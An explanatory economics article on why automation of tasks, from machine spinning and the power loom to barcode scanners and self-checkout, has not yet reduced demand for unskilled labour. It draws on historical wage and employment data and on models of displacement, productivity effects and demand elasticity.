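# Why automating individual tasks has not yet reduced demand for unskilled labour, from machine spinning to on-demand services

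## Tasks, jobs and what demand for unskilled labour means

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Since the late eighteenth century it has spread to many activities, including spinning thread, connecting telephone calls and adding up shopping bills. Jobs that take little training have still survived in large numbers, and in some periods their number grew. Economists explain this by how much of a job a machine can do, how much sales grow when production gets cheaper, and where displaced workers go next. They disagree about how good the record is, because a job can survive while its pay falls, and some unskilled occupations did disappear.

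The supermarket checkout shows the puzzle on a small scale. In June 1974 a Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, became the first to scan barcodes at the till, and within ten years about a third of American supermarkets had scanners. Basker (2012), in *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, compared stores before and after installation and found that labour productivity, measured as revenue per dollar of payroll, rose by about 4.5 per cent in the first few years. Revenue did not change, so the gain came from a smaller payroll. The US Department of Agriculture had predicted that cashiers would work up to 18 or 19 per cent faster once every product carried a code, and stores did need fewer cashiers at any one time. As Caicedo recalls in *The Barcodes Are Coming!*, the barcode was for a while supposed to make retail workers obsolete.

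Barcode scanning did not at first reduce the number of cashiers. In 1998, twenty-four years after the first scan, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's labour-market agency, counted at least 2 million cashiers and expected the occupation to be among the ten adding the most jobs over the next decade. *Job Outlook for Cashiers*, a careers site's reprint of the Bureau's data, puts the number at 3,555,500 in 2016. By 2025 it had fallen by about an eighth, to 3,106,300, according to the Bureau's *Cashiers* page, which forecasts a further fall of 6 per cent by 2035 and attributes it to self-checkout and online shopping.

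### Tasks and jobs

A task is one activity within a job, such as scanning a barcode or lifting a patient. A job, or occupation, is a set of tasks that an employer pays one worker to do. Cashiers greet customers, take payment, bag the shopping, handle returns, answer questions about store policy and count the till at the start and end of a shift. They check the age of anyone buying alcohol, and some also stock shelves or mop the floor. Scanners replaced keying in prices, but someone still had to do the other tasks.

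Typists had no such protection. In 1985 the Bureau's economists expected word processors to reduce typists' share of employment in virtually every industry. Silvestri and Lukasiewicz (1985), in *Occupational employment projections*, still thought the number of typists would rise in many industries because those industries would grow. Twelve years later, the Bureau's *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* found that employers had cut their use of typists by more than the Bureau had predicted. The likely reason is that typing was nearly the whole job, so little work remained for typists once office workers could produce clean text themselves.

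Self-checkout falls somewhere between these cases. Andrews, in *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, used employment data and interviews with store managers and union officials, and found that cashiers did less scanning and more supervising. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), which draws on interviews with cashiers, disputes that this is automation, since unpaid customers take over the scanning. The store pays for fewer hours of scanning either way, so the distinction hardly matters to the cashier, but it matters a good deal in working out how much the new equipment saves.

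The distinction between tasks and jobs also holds for highly trained work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would soon outdo them. Ten years later, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products with regulatory clearance, and radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading a scan, radiologists check it against the patient's history, judge how urgent the case is, tell other doctors what they found and sign the report.

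In a 2026 talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, the economist Luis Garicano gave some reasons why employers do not simply split such bundles and keep people only for the remaining tasks. The tasks may have to happen in step with one another, knowledge gained in one may help with the next, or the employer may be able to measure only their joint result. At a checkout, the link between tasks is mostly timing, because the customer wants to pay, pack and complain about a price in the same two minutes. That link is fairly weak, which may be why self-checkout could loosen it.

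Automating part of a job can also make the remaining part more valuable. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, gives the example of construction. Cranes, excavators and nail guns have taken over much of the physical effort, and a given project needs far fewer people than it did fifty years earlier. But people still have to operate the machines, and a worker driving a front-end loader gets far more done in a day than one with a shovel. Autor says that whether workers gain from this depends on three conditions. They must be able to use the machines, and a worker who can handle only a shovel will probably see falling wages. Buyers must want more construction as it gets cheaper. And the trade must not attract too many newcomers, which is the hardest condition to meet when almost anyone can learn the work.

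### Unskilled labour

Unskilled labour is work that most adults can learn in days or weeks. The Social Security Administration's *Skill requirements*, the regulation that US officials use in disability cases, defines it as jobs a person can usually learn in 30 days, and adds that such a job "may or may not require considerable strength". The term refers to how long the work takes to learn, not how hard it is. Cashiers need no formal education and train for a few weeks at most, but they spend their shifts standing, repeating the same movements and calming dissatisfied customers. Their median pay in May 2025 was $15.81 an hour, compared with $24.51 for all occupations.

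The regulation also describes unskilled work as needing "little or no judgment", which is doubtful. Cleaning, serving food and caring for people at home all require a worker to adapt to the situation, recognise objects and talk to others. Most adults can already do these things, so the training is short, but engineers have found them very difficult to program. Economists later built a model of computerisation on that contrast. The pay is low more because many people can learn these jobs in a fortnight than because the work needs little judgment. Autor (2022) starts from the premise that earnings depend on what workers can do and how scarce they are.

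Automation can shorten the training a job requires. In 1976 a store manager told the trade magazine *Progressive Grocer* that teaching new cashiers to distinguish a Rome apple from a Delicious took time and did not work very well, whereas they memorised codes quickly. With scanners, cashiers in Pennsylvania also no longer needed to know which magazines were taxable. Basker found tentative evidence that scanners shifted demand towards less skilled staff. A job that becomes easier to learn is open to more applicants, which may both preserve the job and hold down its wage.

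Surveys record schooling more often than training time, so many studies use workers with no more than a high-school education as a proxy for unskilled, or "low-skill", labour. The proxy is imprecise because it includes an electrician who left school at eighteen and spent years learning the trade, but excludes a graduate working as a cashier. If a machinist without a degree loses a factory job and becomes a cleaner, the number of unskilled jobs rises by one even though the market for less-educated workers has got worse.

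### Three claims about demand

Labour demand is the number of hours that employers would buy at each possible wage. Employment is the number of people who actually have jobs, and it depends just as much on how many people want the work at the going rate. So when somebody says that unskilled work "held up" against the machines, the claim could be any of these:

- **Employment held up.** At least as many people work in unskilled jobs as before.
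- **Absolute demand held up.** At a given real wage (the wage after inflation), employers would buy at least as many unskilled hours as before.
- **Relative demand held up.** Demand for unskilled labour kept pace with demand for skilled labour.

Employment of unskilled workers, absolute demand for their labour and demand relative to skilled labour can move in different directions. If a factory closes and its workers all look for cleaning jobs, the number of cleaners can rise even though demand for them has not, because no employer wants more cleaning at the old wage. If employers at today's wages want 10 per cent more unskilled hours and 40 per cent more skilled ones, absolute demand for unskilled labour has risen but relative demand has fallen. Demand can also rise while employment falls, if a generation stays at school longer and fewer people will take unskilled jobs.

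Autor (2024) points out in the slides *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* that real wages in the United States fell after 1980 among workers without a college education, although their supply relative to graduates was shrinking. Growing scarcity should have helped their pay, so the fall suggests that relative demand for them weakened, whatever was happening to the number of unskilled jobs.

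The choice of dates matters too. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, found that low-paid service jobs grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s but stopped growing after 2010. They measure occupations mainly as shares of all jobs, so the number of workers in these jobs could still have risen as the economy grew. In retail sales, however, the number of workers itself fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while the US economy added more than 19 million jobs.

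### Reading wages and employment together

Nobody can observe labour demand directly, but wages and employment together give a good indication of which way it moved.

| Employment | Real wages | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | Demand rose |
| Rises | Fall | More workers competed for the jobs |
| Falls | Rise | Workers became scarcer |
| Falls | Fall | Demand fell |

Employers normally buy less labour when it costs more, so if they are paying more and still hiring more, their demand for workers must have risen. Mixed cases are less informative. If employment rises while wages fall, more people must have been looking for such work, but demand may have risen too, stayed the same or even fallen slightly.

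Autor's 2014 paper contains an example of each kind. In low-paid manual and service jobs in the United States, employment and wages both rose in the 1990s. After 2000, employment grew even faster, but wages fell. Autor's "strong hunch" is that people who would earlier have had middle-paid office or factory jobs were now competing for this work. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*, a summary of a later review by Autor, gives the same explanation for falling wages in low-paid jobs.

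The test can mislead. A higher minimum wage can raise pay and reduce hiring even when workers are not scarce. If a firm dismisses its lowest-paid staff, its average wage goes up even though nobody got a rise. Wages in one trade also have to be compared with wages elsewhere. From 1979 to 1982 real hourly pay fell by 9.3 per cent in American food stores, but it also fell by 7.3 per cent in clothing and general-merchandise stores, which were much slower to adopt scanners, so the fall in food stores is weak evidence that scanners lowered pay. Between 1983 and 1989 the gap was wider, with a fall of 16 per cent in food stores and 4 to 6 per cent in the others. Basker considers even this inconclusive, partly because fewer than half of food stores had scanners, and cites a study by Budd and McCall which concluded that scanners may have limited the fall in grocery pay. The millions of cashiers who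 remained are therefore good evidence for the claim about employment, but much weaker evidence for either claim about demand.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Automation can both lower and raise demand for labour. The usual terms for these effects come from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which treats production as a list of tasks that either people or machines can do. For a shirt, the tasks are design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and selling. The displacement effect is the fall in labour demand when a machine takes over a task. The productivity effect is the rise in labour demand when automation makes output cheaper and people buy more of it, or of other things. New tasks are activities that did not exist before and that employers give to people, which restores some of the demand that machines removed.

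Suppose a workshop employs 100 people who each make ten shirts a week, or 1,000 in total. A machine then halves the labour needed for each shirt, so each worker can make twenty. At the same wage, the number of workers the owner wants depends entirely on sales. If weekly sales double to 2,000 shirts, the workshop still needs 100 people. If they rise to 2,500, it needs 125. If they rise to only 1,500, it needs 75, even though it sells 50% more shirts than before.

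Whether sales double depends on how far the price falls and how buyers respond. If wages were the only cost and the machine were free, the price could halve. If wages were half the cost, the price would fall by only a quarter. For sales to double after that smaller cut, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 2.4, meaning that each 1 per cent cut in price raises sales by roughly 2.4 per cent. Demand for few products responds so strongly for long, and the response tends to weaken as a market matures.

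Jobs lost in the workshop can be replaced elsewhere in the economy. Suppose each worker earns $100 a week and wages are the only cost, so that a shirt sells for $10 before the machine and $5 after it. With sales of 1,500, customers spend $7,500 on shirts instead of $10,000. They have $2,500 left for other things, and if labour at the same wage is the only cost there too, that money employs 25 people, as many as the workshop let go. In practice, part of the saving goes to whoever owns the machine, and the new jobs may be in another town or need training that the shirtmakers lack. If shirt sales instead grow so much that customers spend more on shirts than before, they have less to spend on other things, and jobs elsewhere may be lost. Employment in one occupation is therefore a poor guide to demand for unskilled labour as a whole.

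So the machines most dangerous to workers may be mediocre ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are good enough to replace people but not enough better than them to cut costs by much. Their example is automated customer service, and self-checkout may be another. When a union-backed ballot proposal in Oregon would have limited stores to two kiosks each, IZA World of Labor's *Self-checkout and Neo-Luddism* (2019) replied that kiosks lower costs, competition passes the saving on to shoppers, and the extra demand makes up for at least part of the lost work. This reasoning, known as the productivity effect, is sound. But if customers do the scanning unpaid and theft rises, as critics of self-service complain, the saving may be small and the offset even smaller.

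For the economy as a whole, Acemoglu and Restrepo measure labour demand by the wage bill, which is total wages paid:

wage bill = value added × labour's share of value added

In the simplest version of their model, tasks lie along a line from N − 1 to N, machines do those up to a point I, and labour's share of value added is N − I. Automation reduces that share by raising I, while new tasks increase it by raising N. If automation cuts labour's share from 60 to 54 per cent, value added has to grow by about 11 per cent to keep the wage bill unchanged.

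The method gives very different results for two periods in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by about 0.48 per cent a year, and new tasks added back 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70 per cent a year, and new tasks added back only 0.35 per cent. Productivity growth also slowed, and growth in the wage bill per head fell from 2.5 to 1.33 per cent a year. These figures are inferences from industry accounts. The method counts as automation any fall in labour's share of an industry's income that wages and the cost of capital can't explain, so the estimate could include the effects of offshoring or greater market power.

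The estimates also cover workers of every skill level, and new tasks do not necessarily go to the people whose old ones disappeared. Many of Acemoglu and Restrepo's recent examples, such as database design and computer security, need long training, though others need very little. Deming and colleagues found that online shopping eliminated sales jobs but increased the number of van drivers, shelf stockers and people who pack orders in warehouses.

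## 1780–1840: machine spinning, the cotton gin and the hand work they created

To make cotton cloth, workers picked the cotton, removed the seeds, spun the fibre into yarn and wove the yarn. In the late eighteenth century inventors mechanised cleaning and spinning, while picking and weaving remained hand work. Cloth became cheaper and people bought far more of it. Each piece still took as many hours to weave as before, so the machines that replaced spinners raised the demand for weavers.

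In the shirt workshop described earlier, a machine halved the labour in each shirt, so sales had to double to keep everyone in work. But any rise in sales increases demand for workers in a neighbouring step still done by hand. Suppose a piece of cloth costs 60 pence, 40 for the yarn and 20 for the weaving, and machines cut the cost of the yarn to 10. The cloth now costs 30 pence, and if sales rise by half, so does demand for weavers.

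Machines greatly reduced the labour needed to spin cotton. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Britain's yearly imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. Much of the cloth was sold abroad, so the industry could keep growing long after British households had bought all the calico they wanted. Cotton goods rose from 6 per cent of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42 per cent thirty years later.

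### The hand spinners

The women who had spun at home lost their work first. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, spun wool, flax or cotton by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, with some children. Many also did farm work and depended on spinning in the months when farms had no work for them. Humphries and Schneider (2018) calculate in *Stranded spinsters* that Britain may have needed more than 500,000 full-time spinners as early as 1750, which made spinning the largest manufacturing job in the country.

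Demand for yarn could not grow fast enough to save these jobs. The labour needed to make a pound of cotton yarn fell by a factor of more than 160, while cotton imports rose only twelvefold. In the 1790s the mills paid about twice what hand spinning had paid, but they needed far fewer people. The early mills also stood beside fast rivers, often in remote places, while hand spinners lived all over Britain. A farm labourer's wife in Suffolk could not take a job in a Derbyshire mill without moving her family to a place that had little work for her husband. Many mill owners recruited orphans from the workhouses instead. By 1851 factory spinning employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of these workers were men and boys.

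No one collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider compared surveys of individual places. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young found spinning in more than half of the places he described, and women could easily find work. In the 1830s a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes about work for women, and 1,563 replied. About 14 per cent had none, and 34 per cent had little or only irregular work. Among the places that appear in both surveys, more than 40 per cent had spinning in Young's time and none had it in the 1830s. The mills did not cause all of the decline in women's work, because farm work for women was also declining in the grain-growing counties, but a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

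The families became dependent on men's wages, which were often too low to support them, and many turned to parish relief. Humphries and Schneider think this helps explain how households with a single male earner became normal in Britain. Other historians have attributed the change to women choosing to leave paid work. Rioters broke spinning machines in the 1770s, and a booklet of 1780 proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year, but the government did nothing.

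### The boom in handloom weaving

Cheap yarn created plenty of work for weavers. Manufacturers supplied the yarn and paid for each finished piece, which the weaver wove at home, often with the family's help. Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in one place but elsewhere describe weaving as easy to learn and cheap to take up, which suggests that at least the plainer work was close to unskilled labour. Weaving attracted thousands of newcomers, including many former spinners.

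The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016) that a hand-loom weaver around 1770 earned about as much as a building labourer. Earnings on coarse cloth were high for a while around 1780, then fell back. They surged in the late 1790s and stayed above labourers' pay for most of the next twenty years, at times reaching two or three times as much. The number of weavers peaked at close to 250,000 between 1810 and 1820, when about one British man in ten was weaving cotton.

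Weavers' employment and pay both rose in the 1790s, so demand for them must have risen. Pay rose for other workers too. The economic history *The Industrial Revolution* cites a witness who told an inquiry in 1808 that farm labourers' pay near Bolton, in Lancashire, had risen from 2s. 4d. a day to at least 3s. when weaving paid well. He said nobody would work outdoors if they could get weaving.

### The cotton gin and slavery

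The spinning mills also needed raw cotton, and in the American South the slow step was cleaning it. The type of cotton that grew well inland had fibres that clung to the seeds, and workers had to pull them apart by hand. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 did this mechanically. Planting, weeding and picking were still done by hand, so each extra bale needed more labour in the fields. The American crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821.

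Planters met this demand by forcing enslaved people to work harder and to move across the Deep South to clear and farm new land. Acemoglu and Johnson complain that several economic historians praise the gin's contribution to British industry without mentioning any of this.

Employers who want more free workers have to offer better pay, because those workers can go elsewhere. Enslaved workers could not leave, so the higher value of their labour went to their owners and gave planters a stronger reason to buy people and make them work faster. Higher demand therefore benefits workers only if they can refuse the job. Lancashire weavers had no vote and could not legally form a union, but they could work for another manufacturer, and while weavers were scarce that was enough to get them good pay.

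### How high pay brought the power loom into use

Weavers' high pay also made it worth replacing them with machines. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it without making it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, its shuttle crossed the cloth only about 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver.

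According to Allen, such a poor machine could compete partly because mills ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, who earned less than handloom weavers. Another invention of 1803, the dressing machine, stiffened the yarn with flour paste before it went on the loom, so that one weaver with an assistant could mind two looms. But the mills also needed a high price for their cloth, and the handloom weavers' earnings kept that price up.

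Allen starts from the price of a standard piece of cotton cloth, which had to cover the yarn, the manufacturer's costs and the weaver's pay. This price averaged 279 pence from 1800 to 1814, and would have been 249 if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage. He then calculates the return on a mill with 100 power looms at each price, assuming that investors wanted 10 to 15 per cent. At the actual price, a loom could meet that target at 36 to 38 crossings a minute, very close to the speed of Horrocks's machine. At the lower price, it would have needed about 64 crossings a minute, and Allen dates looms that fast to 1822. Weavers' high earnings therefore brought the power loom into use roughly twenty years sooner.

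Allen goes further and suggests that without the boom the power loom might never have appeared, since nobody would have paid for two decades of improvements before earning anything. That is harder to accept, because the calculation covers one type of cloth and inventors sometimes persist at a loss, as Cartwright did. Evidence from Ulster gives better support to the general link between wages and machines. Labour there was very cheap, and linen weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s although a cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen. After famine and emigration reduced the workforce, wages rose in the 1850s and manufacturers began to install power looms.

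Allen has likewise argued that spinners' high pay gave inventors a reason to replace them. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, reject this because they found that hand spinners were not highly paid. Their evidence does not affect the argument about weaving, where several sources record high pay.

### Falling pay in a growing trade

The fullest figures on weavers' numbers and pay come from the statistician George Henry Wood, whose series Acemoglu and Johnson reprint.

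| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay (pence) | Weavers in factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 11,000 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 75 | 56,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | – |

In 1806 a handloom weaver earned twice as much as a cotton factory worker, but by 1820 he earned a fifth less. A parliamentary committee later calculated that the average quantity of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could buy with his weekly income had fallen by more than half between about 1800 and the early 1820s.

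The power loom can't explain most of the early fall in hand weavers' pay. Britain had only 14,150 power looms in 1820. If each ran at a hand weaver's speed for a factory's longer hours, they did the work of perhaps 20,000 to 25,000 hand weavers, about a tenth of the trade. *The Industrial Revolution* makes the same point about a strike by 10,000 weavers in 1813, when the power loom was still in its infancy. The number of weavers grew by almost a third between 1806 and 1820 while their pay collapsed, which suggests that too many people were competing for the work. Almost anyone could learn to weave plain cotton, and the good years had drawn many people into the trade. After 1815, soldiers and sailors returning from the wars with France also needed jobs.

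Employment fell much later than pay. There were as many handloom weavers in 1831 as in 1820, although they earned a quarter less. Some preferred poverty at home to factory discipline, but most had few alternatives. The mills hired mainly women and children, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to employ the men. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) describes how men leaving trades such as handloom weaving took up framework knitting, making stockings on a hand-operated machine that was also easy to learn. They pushed down earnings there too.

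### Ricardo changes his mind

Weaving created new jobs as machines took over spinning, but Schneider's parish evidence shows that these jobs were in the northern textile districts and went mainly to men, while much of the lost spinning had been women's work in villages elsewhere. Most economists of the period nonetheless expected machinery to be good for workers. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote that weaving had absorbed any surplus labour from spinning, and that many economists therefore expected every new machine to be similarly painless.

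In 1819 David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He accepted that a machine might put stocking makers out of work if output rose faster than sales, but he assumed that the capital that had employed them would employ just as many people making something else. He withdrew this view in 1821, in a chapter called "On Machinery" that he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

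The chapter's main example is a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year employing workers. They produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, leaving him £2,000 in profit. One year he has half of them build a machine, so he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessaries. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left to employ labour, less than half as much as before. If the machine keeps his profit at £2,000, he is no worse off, but many of his workers have lost their jobs. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

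The harm in his example comes from suddenly moving labour from producing necessities to building a machine. He thought real inventions usually spread gradually and used newly saved capital, so he did not conclude that machines always reduce employment. Cheaper goods would also let the rich save more, and those savings would in time employ more people. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ no one in Britain.

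Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced Ricardo. He entered Parliament in 1819, at the height of their protests, and sat on a committee on poor relief. This is plausible, but his chapter on machinery doesn't mention handloom weavers, and its argument resembles one he had rejected when the economist John Barton put it to him in 1817. Ricardo didn't persuade everyone. In 1830 McCulloch, another prominent economist, still held that machinery usually increased the demand for labour, and Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, allowed only two exceptions, one of them Ricardo's.

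### The end of hand weaving

The power loom's effective speed rose from 35 shuttle crossings a minute in 1803 to about 76 in 1822 and 130 in 1842. In the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver in a cottage. Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, and from then on the number of hand weavers fell quickly, to 135,000 in 1839 and 3,000 in 1862.

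Total employment in the cotton industry, including both factories and hand weaving, fell from about 427,000 in 1831 to 330,000 in 1847, then rose to 455,000 in 1862, when almost all of the workers were in factories. Machine spinning had created a great deal of work for hand weavers, and for about twenty years it paid them well, but the work lasted only until machines could weave more cheaply.

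## 1850–1910: factories that replaced craft workers with less skilled ones

Plain handloom weaving was easy to learn, so the power loom mostly replaced one kind of low-skill work with another. In the United States after 1850, however, factories took over trades that had required years of apprenticeship, such as shoemaking and blacksmithing, and gave most of the work to people who had learned only a small part of it. This change, which economic historians call deskilling, raised demand for workers with little training. Factory goods also became cheaper, and people bought so much more of them that some industries kept adding workers for a century, even though each item took less and less labour.

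A craftsman could make a product from start to finish. Factory owners broke the job into simple steps and bought specialised machines for many of them. Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, describe a plant making curved needles for sewing machines, with separate machines for cutting, pointing, grooving and bending the needles and scouring out their eyes. Each machine needed an operative to feed and tend it, who could learn the work much faster than an apprentice learned a craft. Factories also needed a few mechanics to install and repair the equipment. In one sewing-machine factory, 3 of the 57 workers were machinists.

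### The Hand and Machine Labor study

The best evidence on deskilling comes from *Hand and Machine Labor*, a government report published in 1899. Congress had asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll D. Wright, in 1894 to investigate how machinery affected workers and the cost of production. The report runs to almost 1,600 pages and covers 672 products, 626 of them manufactured goods. For each product, Wright's staff listed every task needed to make a fixed quantity by hand and in a modern factory, along with the worker's occupation, the time taken, the tools and any steam or water power. Because hand production was already dying out, the staff had to search for old records or people who had once done the work for about three-quarters of the products. One set of figures dated from 1813.

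One entry covers 100 pairs of men's laced shoes. A shoemaker working by hand performed 72 tasks. He carved a wooden form, called a last, to fit each customer's feet, which took 54 minutes a pair. The factory bought ready-made lasts in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs. It divided the work into 173 tasks, 80 of which used steam power.

Wright admitted that his office could not calculate averages from so much detail, and historians made little use of the report until computers could process the data. In *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019), Atack, Margo and Rhode found that factories needed on average about a seventh of the labour time that hand production did. A third of the factory tasks were new, such as stoking the steam engine, supervising the workers and inspecting the finished goods.

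These new tasks took up 16 per cent of factory labour time, while the hand tasks that factories dropped had taken only 3 per cent of hand-production time. Atack and colleagues conclude that new tasks added to the demand for labour, but the two percentages are of different totals. Factories needed only a seventh of the hours to make each item, so 16 per cent of their time equals about 2 per cent of hand-production time. The new tasks therefore added slightly less work per item than the dropped tasks had taken. Manufacturing employed far more people at the end of the century mainly because it produced so much more.

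### Why the work needed less skill

In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode used the survey to compare who did the same operation under each method. They sorted 1,703 job titles into white-collar workers, skilled craft workers, operatives and common labourers. Their scheme goes back to a census official who in 1917 described operatives' jobs as needing "only a short period or no period of preliminary training", which is close to the usual meaning of unskilled labour.

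Across 4,398 matched operations, skilled workers' average share of working time fell from 44 per cent in hand production to 13 per cent in factories, while operatives' share rose from about 50 to 83 per cent. With more weight given to longer operations, the skilled share fell less, from 37 to 16 per cent. In 30 per cent of operations, less skilled workers completely replaced skilled ones.

Steam power was probably not the only cause, because skilled workers' share of the time also fell in the roughly 45 per cent of factory operations that used no steam or water power. It fell by about 25 percentage points in these unpowered operations and 36 points in powered ones.

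Even the gap between those two figures may not measure the effect of power, because owners chose where to install it. To get round this, a member of the team who knew the history of technology sorted the verbs in the task descriptions without looking at the rest of the data. Machines of the 1890s could plausibly do some of these things, such as cutting and sewing, but not others, such as overseeing and marking. The team then used only the differences in power that this sorting predicted. They found that power made deskilling about 10 percentage points more likely. Factories used power in 55 per cent of operations, and deskilling occurred in 36 per cent, so the share of deskilling that power explains is

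0.101 × 0.553 ÷ 0.357 ≈ 16 per cent

A simple regression without the verbs gives only 7 per cent.

The division of labour explains much more. In the hand shops, the average worker performed 49 per cent of the operations in making a product, compared with 9 per cent in the factories. This difference accounts for about 46 per cent of the deskilling, and larger production runs account for another 17 per cent. A shoemaker who does every step earns a craftsman's pay even while he is sorting leather. Once the owner has divided the work, he can hire someone cheaper for the sorting, whether or not he has a steam engine. But he needs enough sorting to fill that person's day. The shoe factory in the survey made 1,500 pairs, and railways and canals had opened markets large enough for that output.

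Atack and colleagues do not present the figures for division of labour and scale as proof of cause and effect. A large supply of cheap labour, which immigration was increasing, could have led owners both to divide the work and to hire less skilled people, for example. But other evidence supports the emphasis on organisation. In the 1880 census of manufactures, Katz and Margo found that establishments with steam power employed a larger proportion of unskilled workers, but the difference disappeared when they compared establishments of the same size. Power also explains only between a quarter and a third of factories' advantage in labour time, according to Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*.

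Wright's staff chose the most modern factories, so the survey probably exaggerates how far deskilling had gone in manufacturing as a whole. It also did not track what happened to craftsmen who lost work. Many blacksmiths, for example, turned to repairs because they could not match factory prices for rakes and ploughs. By the end of the century, so few still made new goods that the manufacturing census stopped counting blacksmithing as an industry.

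### The economy outside the factories

Most Americans did not work in manufacturing, and Katz and Margo found that the rest of the economy developed differently. Their estimates use census records, adjusted to account for child workers and, in 1850, enslaved people.

| Share of workers (%) | Manufacturing, 1850 | Manufacturing, 1910 | Whole economy, 1850 | Whole economy, 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
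| White-collar workers | 3 | 12 | 7 | 20 |
| Craft workers | 39 | 23 | 12 | 12 |
| Operatives, labourers and service workers off the farm | 58 | 65 | 29 | 38 |
| Farm labourers | – | – | 29 | 14 |
| Farmers and farm supervisors | – | – | 24 | 17 |

Between 1850 and 1910, craft workers' share of manufacturing jobs fell by a large part, but their share of all jobs held steady, partly because growing cities needed carpenters and masons. Low-skill jobs, including farm labour, fell from 57.5 to 51.8 per cent of all jobs, because farm labour's share shrank faster than the share of low-skill jobs in factories and services grew. The number of low-skill jobs still rose, because the American workforce grew several times over, and growth of 11 per cent would have been enough to prevent a fall.

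Judging by wages, demand for unskilled labour seems to have roughly kept up with demand for craftsmen but fallen behind demand for clerks, who could keep accounts and write letters. Katz and Margo used the pay records of civilians hired at army forts. A craftsman earned 1.94 times as much as a common labourer in the 1820s and 1.95 times as much in the 1870s. The ratio for clerks rose from 1.89 to 2.24, even though clerks were becoming more numerous. These wages cover only free white men with typical skills for their occupation, and the series stops in 1880.

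According to research that Atack and colleagues cite, manufacturers who invested in more equipment tended to need relatively more low-skilled labour until around 1890, and relatively more skilled labour afterwards. The main reasons for the change were electric power and continuous production, in which materials flow through the plant with little handling. Electricity eliminated the unskilled jobs of moving heavy materials around the factory, and the new plants needed blue-collar workers who had been to school. The change went well beyond manufacturing. Liu, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, matched descriptions of inventions to occupations and found that twentieth-century technology consistently raised demand for occupations with better-educated and better-paid workers.

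Deskilling continued after 1890. Factory operatives had far less to learn than craftsmen until well into the twentieth century, and, much later, navigation software made driving for hire easier to learn.

### Cotton, steel and the elasticity rule

Deskilling changed who did the work, but the total amount of work depended on how much the factories sold. The economist James Bessen has studied this relationship in American industries over two centuries. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Steel employment also grew for decades after American producers adopted the Bessemer process, a cheap way of making steel, in 1856. Employment later fell in both industries. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) counts 350,000 production workers in cotton and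 synthetic textiles in 1950 but only 16,000 in 2011. In steel the number fell from 550,000 to 100,000.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, argues that the reversal came from a change in how customers responded to lower prices. Faster automation does not explain it, because output per hour in textiles grew by about 3 per cent a year in the nineteenth century, when employment was rising, and at a similar rate over the whole period to 1995. He also derives a simple rule for when automation adds jobs.

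Suppose each worker makes A yards of cloth a day, so L workers make A × L yards. Bessen assumes that competition makes prices fall in line with the labour saved. If w is the daily wage, the price of a yard is

p = w ÷ A

Let D(p) be the number of yards that customers buy at that price. The mills make only what they can sell, so A × L = D(p), and the number of workers is

L = D(p) ÷ A

If output per worker rises by 1 per cent while the wage stays the same, the price falls by about 1 per cent. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, customers then buy about ε per cent more. But each yard needs 1 per cent less labour, so employment changes by about ε − 1 per cent. Employment rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one.

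With these assumptions, everything customers spend on cloth goes to wages. Employment therefore grows if a lower price makes them spend more on cloth in total, and shrinks if it makes them spend less.

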